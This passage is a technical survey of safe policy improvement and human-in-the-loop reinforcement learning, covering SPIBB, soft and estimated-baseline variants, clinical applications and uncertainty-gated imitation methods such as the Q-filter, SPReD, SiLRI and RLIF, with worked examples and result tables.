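Actions with no records are easier to deal with than actions with one or two, because the learner can rule them out, as in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025). Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, found that one earlier method sometimes chose actions with no records, and that it did much better when prevented from doing so.

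Laroche and colleagues showed the problem on a grid of 25 squares, where a move went in the chosen direction 75% of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated records and trained policies on them 100,000 times. An ordinary learner beat the baseline on average, but its worst 1% of runs scored far below the baseline, sometimes even with very large records. The baseline took certain actions so rarely that a large record might contain them only once or twice.

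When the records came instead from a policy that moved at random, the ordinary learner was safe with 100 recorded attempts. A skilled demonstrator can therefore make this problem worse, because someone who rarely makes a particular mistake leaves little evidence of its consequences.

### Baseline bootstrapping

Laroche and colleagues' remedy is safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). It first counts N(s, a), the number of times the record contains action a in situation s, and treats any pair with a count below a threshold m as uncertain. It also estimates from the record how often each action led to each next situation and how much reward it earned.

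It then improves the policy in rounds, beginning with the baseline π_b. Each round estimates the value of every action under the current policy and sets new probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\pi_b(a\mid s) & \text{if } N(s,a)<m,\\[2pt] 1-\sum_{a':\,N(s,a')<m}\pi_b(a'\mid s) & \text{if } a \text{ has the highest value among the other actions},\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Uncertain actions keep their baseline probabilities, and the best of the well-documented actions gets all the remaining probability. If every action in a situation is uncertain, the policy there is the same as the baseline. The process repeats until the policy stops changing. A count is a cruder measure of uncertainty than ensemble disagreement, but the error of an average shrinks at a known rate as the count grows, which makes a proof possible.

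The table shows one situation with a threshold of 20. (In a real record the counts would be roughly in proportion to the baseline probabilities. These are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.)

| Action | Records | Baseline probability | Estimated value | Ordinary learner | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.2 |

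The ordinary learner always picks C. SPIBB has to leave the probability of C at 0.2, because four records are too few to justify changing it, and gives the remaining 0.8 to B. The estimated values are 0.74 for the baseline, 0.84 for SPIBB and 1.0 for the ordinary learner.

Now suppose C is a human mistake that happened to turn out well four times, and its true value is 0.1. The ordinary learner gets 0.1, the baseline 0.56 and SPIBB 0.66. SPIBB is still 0.10 ahead of the baseline because both choose C equally often, so C's value does not affect the difference between them. This makes SPIBB safe, but it also means that SPIBB cannot remove the mistake and still chooses C 20% of the time.

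With a threshold of 3, C would count as well documented, and SPIBB would choose it every time, as the ordinary learner does. With a threshold of 100, only A would have enough records, so SPIBB would reproduce the baseline and miss the improvement from B.

A cloned policy that always takes the likeliest action would choose A here, because people chose it most often. SPIBB drops A because the record contains enough evidence that B is better. SPIBB can therefore correct a widespread habit, provided that people did something better often enough to pass the threshold. It preserves rare slips, which majority voting would remove while keeping the habit.

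### Letting the learner drop a rare action

Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can lower an uncertain action's probability but never raise it. When C's estimate is 1.0, both SPIBB and the variant choose C 20% of the time. If C's estimate is 0.3, SPIBB still chooses C 20% of the time, but the variant always chooses B.

This removes the mistake based on only four records. If those records were unrepresentative by chance and C is really worth 1.0, the variant gets 0.8, compared with SPIBB's 0.84. If B is also worth only 0.65, the variant gets 0.65, which is less than the baseline's 0.695. The variant therefore has no safety guarantee.

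The variant nevertheless beat SPIBB in most of the tests, both on average and in its worst runs. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to the baseline's tendency to choose better-than-average actions, which means that a rarely chosen action is somewhat more likely to be a bad one. When a random policy produced the records, how often an action appeared was unrelated to how good it was, and SPIBB did slightly better than the variant.

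### What the safety theorem guarantees

Let ρ(π, M) be the expected discounted total reward of policy π in environment M. M* is the real environment, and M̂ is the model estimated from the record. With probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy π satisfies

$$\rho(\pi,M^*)-\rho(\pi_b,M^*)\;\ge\;\big[\rho(\pi,\hat M)-\rho(\pi_b,\hat M)\big]-\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}.$$

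Here V_max is the largest possible size of the total reward, γ the discount factor, m the threshold, |S| the number of situations and |A| the number of actions. The true improvement over the baseline is at least the model's predicted improvement minus an allowance for estimation error. The theorem assumes that the baseline produced the record.

Quadrupling the threshold halves the allowance. It also tends to reduce the predicted improvement, because the learner can change fewer decisions. With an extremely high threshold, the learner copies the baseline, which removes both the risk and the gain.

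The allowance is very large at practical thresholds. For the 25-square grid, with four moves, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and a threshold of m = 20, it is about 126, although no policy can score more than 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 32 million. Designers therefore treat m as a setting to tune, and the evidence for using SPIBB at practical thresholds comes from experiments.

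*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) tightened the bound. The original bound contains the factor 2^|S| because an action could lead to any of the |S| situations, and the bound has to cover errors in all those probabilities together. *More for Less* splits each step into a chain of yes-or-no questions, first whether the agent landed in the first situation, then, if not, whether it landed in the second, and so on. Each question involves a single probability, so the logarithm becomes ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ). The chain is used only in the proof, and the algorithm stays the same.

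With 100 situations and four actions, their formula cuts the records needed for each pair from about 100 million to about 21 million. A more exact calculation lowers the number further, but it stays above 10 million, which they call infeasible in practice. They could still use the tighter bound to lower a threshold that already works for SPIBB while keeping the same guarantee. When they ran SPIBB with the lower threshold on the grid, the policy began to beat the baseline with about half as much data.

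### Where the gate helps most

Another method penalises rare actions by subtracting κ/√N(s, a) from the reward, where N(s, a) is the number of times action a was recorded in state s and κ sets the size of the penalty. On the grid, it did very well on average at κ = 0.003, but some runs were disastrous when there were few records. At 0.002 it behaved like the ordinary learner. At 0.004 the agent stayed in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, and never went to the goal. SPIBB was much less sensitive to its threshold than this method was to κ.

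Laroche and colleagues also generated random problems with 50 situations and varied the quality of the baseline. When the baseline was poor, the ordinary learner and the penalty method performed best and were safe, while SPIBB was too cautious when the record was small. Only SPIBB and its variant were safe in the worst 1% of runs when the baseline was nearly optimal. Copying people where data are thin is therefore most useful when they were already good at the task.

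### A budget instead of a cut-off

With a threshold of 20, an action with 19 records cannot gain any probability, while one with 20 records can take nearly all of it. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this cut-off with a budget ε for each situation:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\lvert\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\rvert\le\varepsilon.$$

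The error bound e(s, a) is proportional to 1/√N(s, a), so changing the probability of a rare action uses up more of the budget.

In the example, e is 0.07 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.50 for C, leaving out a constant factor that all three share. Moving a tenth of the probability from A to B uses 0.021 of the budget, and moving it from A to C uses 0.057. With a budget of 0.15, the policy with the highest estimated value never chooses A, and chooses B 68% of the time and C 32%. The soft version can therefore make a rare human mistake more common, whereas SPIBB cannot do this to an action below its threshold. If C's estimated value were 0.3, the same budget would reduce C from 20% to 13%.

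Nadjahi and colleagues' proof that this fallback is safe assumes that, on average, the error bound grows by a factor of less than 1/γ from one step to the next. Scholl and colleagues showed that this need not hold. If an action leads to any of n situations with equal probability, each situation has about 1/n of the action's records, so its error bound is about √n times as large. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of about 1.05, but two equally likely outcomes give about 1.41.

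Scholl and colleagues repaired the proof by requiring that, in every situation, the actions the new policy chooses have an average estimated value at least as high as the baseline's, assuming the baseline takes over afterwards. They also found that the guarantees become useful only with huge amounts of data. The version that performed best in their tests was a heuristic without a proof.

### When nobody knows the baseline

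SPIBB needs the baseline's probabilities, but a hospital's records contain only the treatments that doctors chose. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates each probability as the share of times people took that action in that situation. In the worked example, C's estimated probability would be 4/254, so SPIBB would keep it at 1.6% instead of 20%.

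The estimate adds another allowance to the theorem,

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A|+4\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}},$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward for one step and n the number of separate recordings, such as patients. It lowers the confidence from 1 − δ to 1 − δ − 2δ′. Raising the threshold does nothing to this term. Without it, a designer could pretend that a perfect doctor had produced an empty record and obtain a guarantee of matching that doctor. Thousands of readings from a few patients help much less than readings from many patients, because what happens to a patient at one step affects the later steps.

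Simão and colleagues tested the method on a simulated helicopter. The helicopter scored up to 10 for leaving an area close to one corner, and −1 for flying too fast. They gave partial weight to nearby records of the same action, much as Rigter and colleagues did with nearby attempts. The baseline was a partly trained network, which they estimated by behaviour cloning. The table shows the average score over 1,000 records of each size and, in brackets, how often the new policy beat the true baseline's average of 2.27.

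| Method | 3,000 recorded steps | 10,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned baseline alone | 1.47 (0.2%) | 1.88 (3.2%) |
| Ordinary learner | −0.77 (0.1%) | 0.25 (7.6%) |
| Penalty for rare actions | 0.37 (0.6%) | 3.16 (87.6%) |
| SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 (92.8%) | 3.34 (99.2%) |
| SPIBB, cloned baseline | 2.29 (58.2%) | 2.97 (97.3%) |
| Soft version, true baseline | 2.99 (99.0%) | 3.54 (100%) |
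| Soft version, cloned baseline | 2.48 (76.0%) | 3.30 (99.6%) |

With 10,000 steps, using a clone hurt performance only a little. With 3,000 steps, it reduced how often SPIBB beat the baseline from nearly always to slightly more than half the time, because SPIBB was falling back on a poor copy. Simão and colleagues say the main limitation of these methods is the lack of good ways to measure uncertainty in large problems.

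### Leaving the decision to the person

The method in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) does not need a clone. It recommends an action only if the action has at least m records and its estimated value is no lower than the average result of everything people did in that situation. If no action qualifies, it outputs "defer", and the person decides as usual.

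In the worked example, the average over all 254 records is 0.65. Only B qualifies, so the policy always chooses it. The policy never chooses C, although C's value is unknown, because C's results are already included in the average that B beats. The policy can repeat rare mistakes only in situations where the method defers to recorded human behaviour.

Their guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy loses no more than

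$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\ln\frac{C(m)}{\delta}}$$

compared with the baseline, where C(m) is the number of pairs with at least m records. Situations that people hardly ever met don't loosen the bound. For 100 situations and four actions, all well documented, limiting the loss to 0.1 takes about 330,000 records of each pair, compared with SPIBB's 100 million. That is still far more than a hospital has. At a threshold of 50 the formula allows a loss of about eight times the largest possible score.

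Sharma and colleagues also tested a demonstrator with habitual errors. On a 10-by-10 grid, a simulated expert acted perfectly except in a few squares, where it took the worst action 90% of the time. Their method matched the other methods' average score and outperformed them in the worst runs. SPIBB did worse in its worst runs when it had to estimate the expert's action probabilities.

Designers can also supply knowledge that is missing from the counts. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) specify which situations are unsafe and use the record to work out which actions avoid them. They then restrict the learner to those actions as it improves the policy. This restriction raised both average and worst-case performance, particularly when data were scarce. It could also rule out a dangerous human action that SPIBB would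 have preserved.

### Clinical records

Sharma and colleagues applied their method to records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. With a threshold of 50, it deferred to the clinicians more than 95% of the time, so a doctor could review its few changes quickly. It was the only method they tested whose estimated value was higher than the clinicians' own.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is another common test. The learner chooses doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Treatment can have several goals, and a learner that maximises a weighted sum of them may sacrifice one for another. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) therefore extends the soft version so that the new policy has to match the baseline on every goal separately, within a small tolerance, and applies this method to sepsis records.

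No patient was treated using any of these policies, so the researchers had to judge them from records. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) does so partly by measuring how often a policy agrees with the clinicians. A policy that copied the clinicians exactly, including their errors, would get the best possible score, while one that corrected an error would score lower. The paper interprets a low probability for the clinician's action as a sign that the policy rates the action as poor, but agreement alone cannot show whether the policy or the clinician is wrong.

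Another approach is to reweight the record, giving more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. Suppose treatment involves 20 decisions, and at each one the clinicians choose the new policy's preferred option half the time. Only about one patient in a million then received exactly the treatment the policy recommends, so the estimate depends on a handful of patients, if any. A policy that defers to the clinicians 95% of the time is much easier to judge, because it changes only about one of the 20 decisions, and about half the patients still match.

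The hidden context that misleads cloned policies can make even a precise estimate wrong. For example, 200 patients may have identical charts, although doctors can see that 100 of them are severely ill. A drug raises survival among the severely ill from 40% to 50%. The other 100 have a 90% survival rate with or without it. Doctors give the drug to 80 of the severely ill patients and to nobody else.

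In the record, 40 of the 80 patients who got the drug survive (50%), compared with 98 of the 120 who did not (82%). Both groups are far above a threshold of 20 patients, so SPIBB stops giving the drug. Estimated from the same records, this raises survival from 69% to 82%, but the actual number of survivors falls from 138 to 130 out of 200. The threshold checks only how much evidence there is, so it does not detect bias in that evidence.

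Sharma and colleagues mention silent trials as an alternative to relying on old records. In a silent trial, the policy runs alongside the clinicians, but nobody acts on its recommendations. The trial can show how often the policy disagrees with clinicians about current patients, and clinicians can examine each disagreement. It cannot show what would have happened to those patients under the treatment the policy recommended.

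## Deciding during training when to imitate

Methods such as SPIBB copy people where recorded data is sparse, but a learner that is still practising can gather new data. Its designer has to decide how much each training update should rely on human data. Some methods add human data when the learner is unsure. Others imitate the human's action when its estimated value is higher than that of the learner's. Still others imitate less where people act inconsistently.

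These rules can give opposite instructions at the same moment.

| Learner | People | Gate on the learner's uncertainty | Gate comparing the two actions | Gate on people's consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Consistent | Use human data | Could go either way | Use human data |
| Unsure | Inconsistent | Use human data | Could go either way | Follow the learner |
| Sure its own action is better | Consistent | Follow the learner | Follow the learner | Use human data |
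| Sure its own action is better | Inconsistent | Follow the learner | Follow the learner | Follow the learner |

Human data reduce error only where people make fewer errors than the learner. Neither the learner's uncertainty nor people's inconsistency is enough to identify these cases, because the first is evidence only about the learner's errors and the second only about people's. Comparing the learner's action with the human's takes both kinds of error into account, but the comparison depends on the learner's own value estimates.

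### Adding human data when the learner is unsure

*Offline Robot Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Human Expert Sampling* (Kumar and Kuzovkin, 2022) starts with a large set of recordings from a mediocre program and a smaller set from an expert. Ten critics estimate the value of actions. When the variance of their estimates exceeds a threshold, the next training batch comes from the expert's recordings, and otherwise it comes from the program's.

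This gate controls when expert data enter training, but not which data. Even if the critics disagree about only one corner of the map, the gate draws expert recordings at random from the whole task.

In one test, a simulated robot with a camera had to find a monolith in a field. The records held 10,000 successful attempts by the program and 2,500 by people. When Kumar and Kuzovkin mixed the two sets at random instead of using the gate, they needed about five times as many human recordings to match the gate's learning curve. Training with the gate was also faster than random mixing on two simulated running tasks, where the expert data came from a standard benchmark collection.

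The threshold was a variance of 16 on all three tasks. In the monolith task, the only reward is 1 for arriving. If an attempt ends on arrival, no true value exceeds 1, and estimates between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25. The gate would then open only when the critics' estimates were far outside that range, so it may have been detecting unstable training more than unfamiliar situations.

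Tian, Kang and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Based Dynamic Weighted Experience Replay for Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a live person. They measure uncertainty with dropout, and the person takes over when it reaches a threshold. The method also weights the stored steps. If the store holds n_m machine steps and n_h human steps, a human step has weight 1/(n_m + n_h), and a machine step with uncertainty u_i has weight

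$$w_i=\frac{n_m}{n_m+n_h}\cdot\frac{e^{-u_i}}{\sum_j e^{-u_j}}.$$

With one human step and three machine steps whose uncertainties are 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, the human step has a weight of 0.25 and the machine steps have weights of 0.36, 0.24 and 0.15. The formula moves weight from uncertain machine steps to confident ones, but the average machine step always weighs exactly as much as a human one, so human steps don't get the priority that Tian and colleagues intend.

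In tests on Lunar Lander, a simple simulated spacecraft, the method landed successfully in 84.9% of 4,000 attempts, compared with 74.3% for an earlier method with human guidance and 70.1% for a learner without any. It crashed slightly more often than the earlier method (360 times against 332) but ran out of time much less often. Early in training, people still supplied about a third of the actions.

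Both methods use human data to train value estimates, and neither adds an imitation term, so a human mistake slows training without becoming a permanent target. But both papers assume the people providing the data are close to perfect, and neither tests its method with less skilled people.

A designer could give a language model that learns mathematics by trial and error a worked solution to imitate only when all its own attempts fail. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training compares each score with the average of the eight. If two attempts succeed, they score 0.75 above average and the model learns from them. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing without the worked solution. Checking the final answer would exclude solutions with wrong answers, whether a person or another model wrote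 them, but not solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

### Imitating the human action when it looks better

The best-known gate that compares actions is the Q-filter, which Nair and colleagues proposed in 2018. For each recorded situation, it estimates the value of the human's action a_h and of the action the learner would take now. If the human's is higher, the imitation term applies in full. Otherwise it disappears:

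$$\mathbf{1}\big[Q(s,a_h)>Q(s,\pi(s))\big]\;\lVert\pi(s)-a_h\rVert^2 .$$

Under the yes-or-no rule, a difference of 0.001 between the estimates has the same effect as a difference of 10, even if the estimates are little better than guesses. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the rule with a weight between 0 and 1. Its method, SPReD, trains ten critics. In one version, SPReD-P, the weight is the probability that the human's action is better.

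To derive it, treat the critics' estimates for the human's action as a normal distribution with mean μ_h and standard deviation σ_h, and those for the learner's action as another with μ_π and σ_π. If the two are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean μ_h − μ_π and variance σ_h² + σ_π². The human's action is better when the difference is above zero, which has probability

$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_h-\mu_\pi}{\sqrt{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_\pi^2}}\right),$$

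where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Suppose the human's action has an average estimate of 0.6 and the learner's action has one of 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The fraction is then 0.1/0.283, or 0.35, and the weight is 0.64. If both standard deviations are 0.02 instead, the fraction is 3.5 and the weight is almost 1. The Q-filter imitates at full strength in both cases.

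The other version, SPReD-E, depends on the size of the human's lead. Its weight is

$$e^{(\mu_h-\mu_\pi)/\beta}-1,$$

cut off below 0 and above 1. The scale β is ten times the typical interquartile range of the critics' estimates, meaning the width of their middle half.

| Human's estimate | Learner's estimate | Standard deviation of each | Q-filter | SPReD-P | SPReD-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
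| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |

SPReD-E is far more conservative about imitation. If the value estimates are normally distributed, it gives imitation full weight only when the estimated value of the human's action exceeds that of the agent's by more than about nine standard deviations.

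As uncertainty grows without limit, SPReD-P's imitation weight approaches 0.5 and SPReD-E's approaches 0, whereas SPIBB would copy the demonstrators completely. Which is safest depends on how good the demonstrators are. A weight of 0 removes competent demonstrators' guidance just when the learner's own estimates are least reliable, while a weight of 0.5 keeps pulling the learner towards the recordings even if they are mostly mistakes.

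Halving the imitation weight can also reduce imitation by much less than half. In the earlier one-dimensional example with c = 1 and λ = 9, the learner kept 90% of the demonstrator's error. Halving the weight to 4.5 still leaves 82%. Neither version restrains what a robot tries next, because the weights affect only training on recorded situations. Safe behaviour under uncertainty also requires other measures, such as limits on the robot's movements or a person who can stop it.

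Zhu and colleagues tested SPReD on eight simulated robot tasks. The table shows success rates on four of them, averaged over five runs, after one million steps of practice (ten million for stacking).

| Task | Demonstrations | Q-filter | Q-filter with ten critics | SPReD-P | SPReD-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.20 | 0.792 | 0.880 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Pick up and place | 0.49 | 0.608 | 0.688 | 0.832 | 0.888 |
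| Stack two blocks | 1.00 | 0.048 | 0.144 | 0.840 | 0.920 |
| Stack three blocks | 1.00 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.248 | 0.384 |

The ten-critic Q-filter compares the critics' average estimates, so its results show that the extra critics alone explain little of the gain. SPReD did not win on every task; when a simulated hand had to turn a block, SPReD-E scored 0.832 and the ten-critic Q-filter scored 0.856.

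Trained policies, not people, supplied the demonstrations for all of these tasks, and the researchers added random noise to lower their quality. The tests therefore show how SPReD performs when demonstrations contain random errors, but not when they contain a mistake that a person repeats every time.

SPReD handled slips very well. In the pick-and-place task, Zhu and colleagues mixed one expert recording with 99 random ones. The Q-filter did worse than a learner with no demonstrations, while SPReD still learned the task. Its weights started near 0.5, began to separate after about a million steps, and mostly fell towards zero after that.

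The benefit may come as much from the gradual weight as from an accurate measure of uncertainty. With only two critics, which give a very rough standard deviation, SPReD-P still succeeded 78% of the time at picking and placing, compared with 61% for the Q-filter. A gradual weight doesn't switch back and forth between updates when two actions have similar estimates, as a yes-or-no gate can. SPReD-E needs better estimates of uncertainty, and its success rate fell from 89% to 15% when it had only two critics.

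The formula for SPReD-P also ignores whether each critic rates the human's action above the learner's. Suppose five critics estimate the value of the learner's action at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and each critic's estimate for the human's action is 0.1 higher. All five rate the human's action higher, but the weight is only 0.69 because SPReD-P treats the two sets of estimates as independent and so counts their shared spread as uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues tried two alternatives that don't assume a normal distribution, but these compared estimates from randomly paired critics or from every possible pair, so they didn't use each critic's own comparison either.

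### A hard choice or a gradual one

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, compare the learner's current action with one from the stored data, which may be a human correction or one of the robot's earlier actions. The policy imitates only the action with the higher estimated value. They prefer this hard choice to a gradual mixture, which they argue keeps pulling the policy towards old actions even after the policy has become better.

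This objection applies to SPReD-P but not to SPReD-E. In the last row of the table above, the human's action has the lower estimate, yet SPReD-P's weight is still 0.36, while SPReD-E's is zero. SPReD-P's weight also eventually falls to zero if the critics become accurate and agree.

Making a hard choice between actions can also introduce errors. If the estimates are 0.6 for the human's action and 0.5 for the other action, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the human's action is better with probability 0.64, so choosing it is wrong 36% of the time. Wang and Wang acknowledge that noisy early estimates can lead to poor targets, and they average several critics to reduce the noise.

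When the learner's own action has the highest estimated value, the policy imitates itself and does not change. It can improve only when a stored action, perhaps a random variation that the robot tried, has a higher estimate. SPReD's policy also follows its value estimates directly, so it can move towards actions nobody has tried. This is useful if the estimates are right, but risky otherwise.

On a real robot that picked up a USB plug and inserted it, their fastest version reached 99% success in 30 minutes. HIL-SERL, the method used to train the memory-card arm, took about five hours to reach 100%. On a simulated peg task, the fastest version reached 99% in 0.32 hours, while HIL-SERL took 3.19 hours to reach 100%. But in the simulated comparisons, timing for every method except HIL-SERL started at the first saved version of the policy, which makes HIL-SERL look somewhat slower.

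The experiments do not test the argument for a hard choice, because Wang and Wang changed both how the policy imitates and how the critic learns. They list comparing the separate parts as future work. The SPReD results are more direct evidence and support a gradual weight, but they come only from simulation, with demonstrations from programs.

### Why early critics misjudge people

A standard critic estimates how well an action will turn out if the learner follows its own policy afterward, and early in training that policy is poor. Suppose a person's first move leads to success 90% of the time if the person continues, but only 5% of the time if the learner takes over. If the learner's own first move leads to success 6% of the time, a perfectly accurate critic rates the learner's move higher. The Q-filter then discards a good human action because the learner cannot yet complete the task from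 there.

Wang and Wang avoid this by training their critic on what happened after each recorded action, so the person's first move has a value of about 0.9. But this creates the opposite problem when people rescue the robot. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a human recovery can raise the estimated value of the mistake that made it necessary. If the robot knocks the plug aside and a person picks it up and inserts it, success follows the knock in the recorded data.

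Their own method learns a separate set of values from successful human experience and uses it to stop the main critic from undervaluing human actions. When a person steps in, the method lowers its value estimates for up to ten robot actions just before the intervention. Operators can also mark situations that the robot cannot recover from.

Using many critics may not reveal these errors. SPReD updates all ten of its critics towards the same target on the same data, so they can share a mistake and agree closely. False rewards can also make a critic's estimates wrong. When Zhu and colleagues gave a simulated learner a success signal on 10% of failed steps, the Q-filter learned nothing useful on the pushing task, but SPReD still learned the task.

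### Imitating less where people are inconsistent

Other designers judge the human data without value estimates. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Confidence-Based Demonstrations*, Wang and Taylor train a model to predict the demonstrator's action and estimate its confidence in that prediction. At each step, their method, CHAT, consults this model with some probability. If the model's confidence is above a threshold, the learner takes the predicted action. If not, it takes a default or random action.

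The learner consults the model with a probability that starts near 1 and shrinks at every step. In Keepaway, a simulated soccer game, each step multiplied this probability by 0.999, so it fell to 37% after 1,000 steps and below 1% after 5,000. The demonstrator's habits therefore shape early exploration but do not permanently limit the learner.

In Keepaway, three players try to keep the ball from two opponents. One person demonstrated three styles of play for 20 games each. The table shows how much better CHAT and an earlier method, HAT, performed than an unaided learner at the start of training. HAT followed a decision tree without checking the tree's confidence.

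| Style | Average game | Actions the tree predicted | Head start, HAT | Head start, CHAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only when necessary | 10.5 s | 87.5% | 2.23 | 3.42 |
| Varies between sensible actions | 10.1 s | 67.2% | 1.76 | 3.37 |
| Plays like a novice | 7.45 s | 86.2% | 1.13 | 3.49 |

Predictability was a poor guide to skill here. The novice style was almost as predictable as the best one, while the player who deliberately varied between sensible actions was much less predictable. A gate based on consistency would therefore rely more on the novice's demonstrations than on that player's.

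CHAT nevertheless gave all three learners a similar head start. Wang and Taylor say it succeeded with the novice because it gave less weight to low-confidence actions. The novice's most predictable moves may have been among the better ones. CHAT also used a different kind of model from HAT, so the confidence check does not explain the whole difference.

Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, apply a similar idea to a policy cloned from demonstrations. The robot carries out the cloned action a_b where the clone's uncertainty is below a threshold τ, and adds a learned correction a_r elsewhere:

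$$a=\begin{cases}a_b & \text{if } u(s)<\tau,\\ a_b+a_r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Dodeja and colleagues measure uncertainty by the distance to the nearest recorded situation or by disagreement among several clones. Either way, the learner departs from human behavior where the human data are sparse. SPIBB does the opposite, but this learner can collect new evidence by experimenting. Experimenting is easier to justify in simulation, where they trained the policies before moving them to a real robot.

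The threshold τ shrinks exponentially, so the learner can gradually correct the clone everywhere, reaching the demonstrator's most consistent habits last. If τ starts at 1 and is e^(−t/100,000) after t steps, the learner can correct actions with an uncertainty of 0.1 after about 230,000 steps, and those with an uncertainty of 0.01 after about 460,000.

Real people supplied the demonstrations for the three simulated tasks of lifting a block, moving a can and fitting a nut onto a bolt. Starting from one kind of cloned policy, the method beat every alternative on all three. Ordinary residual learning, with the same improved critic but no uncertainty gate, improved on the clone only at lifting the block. Even with the gate, performance fell temporarily while the learner explored.

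Zhao and colleagues loosen imitation continuously. Their method, SiLRI, fits a model of the human's typical action β(s) and of its standard deviation σ(s), averaged over six directions of movement. Each direction runs from −1 to 1. The method raises the imitation weight λ(s) whenever

$$\lVert\pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert^2>6\,\sigma(s)+0.1,$$

and lowers it towards zero when the learner is inside this limit. If σ is 0.02 and the learner differs from the person in only one direction, it can differ by 0.47 before the weight starts to rise. If σ is 0.2, it can differ by 1.14.

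A small habitual error therefore does little lasting harm, even if the person repeats it every time. But suppose the person's movement is wrong by 0.8 in one direction, with a σ of 0.02. Because the person is so consistent, the limit is tight, and the learner can correct only 0.47 of the error, leaving 0.33.

Harmless differences between drivers have a milder effect. Suppose the same rule applies to steering alone, so that the 6 becomes a 1, and half the drivers steer 0.5 to the left of an obstacle while half steer 0.5 to the right. The average is straight ahead and σ is 0.5, so the limit on the squared difference is 0.6. Steering either way gives a squared difference of 0.25, so the learner can choose either side without a penalty. It loses the drivers' guidance and has to learn from reward that both sides work, but the rule does not force it into the obstacle.

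Zhao and colleagues compared SiLRI with HIL-SERL on eight real-robot tasks. They report that SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL took, saving 18 minutes. The table shows success over 15 trials after training on four of the tasks.

| Task | HIL-SERL | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | 93% | 100% |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 27% | 67% |
| Hang a knot on a hook | 0% | 100% |
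| Pick up a spoon | 47% | 87% |

The robots could rotate freely and move over a larger area than in the original HIL-SERL work, which makes unaided exploration harder and guidance more valuable. On the bin task, imitation mainly saved time, since SiLRI without its imitation term did about as well in the end but took roughly 13 minutes longer.

The operator's skill affected SiLRI less than it affected a method that only imitated. A skilled operator needed 99 steps on average to push the T-shaped block into place, and an unskilled one needed 125. Across one training run with each operator, SiLRI held a success rate of about 74% near the end of an hour. The imitation-only method averaged 63% and varied much more. The experiments show that adjusting the imitation weight helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from basing the weight on human inconsistency.

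ReF-HIL removes the imitation penalty inside a region around human actions. It learns a reference action from successful human experience, and a score that is highest near the actions people took. The learner may follow its value estimates wherever the score is at least 90% of the reference action's score. Outside that region, the method pulls the policy back towards the reference.

If people always take the same action and the reference is that action, the score falls off as e^(−r²/2b²), where r is the distance from that action and b is a width set by the designer. The region then extends to about 0.46b. The learner can correct only habits smaller than this, much as with SiLRI. On five real tasks, ReF-HIL reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of training. Luo and colleagues report that it did better overall than the methods they compared it with, including SiLRI.

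### Learning from the decision to step in

A person may recognise a mistake without knowing how to correct it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash. Copying the driver would only teach the learner to brake late.

RLIF therefore bases its reward on when a person intervenes. The action just before an intervention receives −1, and every other action receives 0. The person's actions stay in the training data, but the learner does not have to imitate them. In simulation, RLIF scored two to three times as high on average as the best method based on DAgger, and its lead was larger when the experts were worse.

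RLIF works only if people are more likely to step in after bad actions. If an operator never notices a certain mistake, the learner receives no penalty for it. If the operator regularly interrupts an unfamiliar but better way of doing the task, the learner learns to avoid it. RLIF has no reward for finishing the task, so a robot that stands still scores well unless the operator treats standing still as a mistake.

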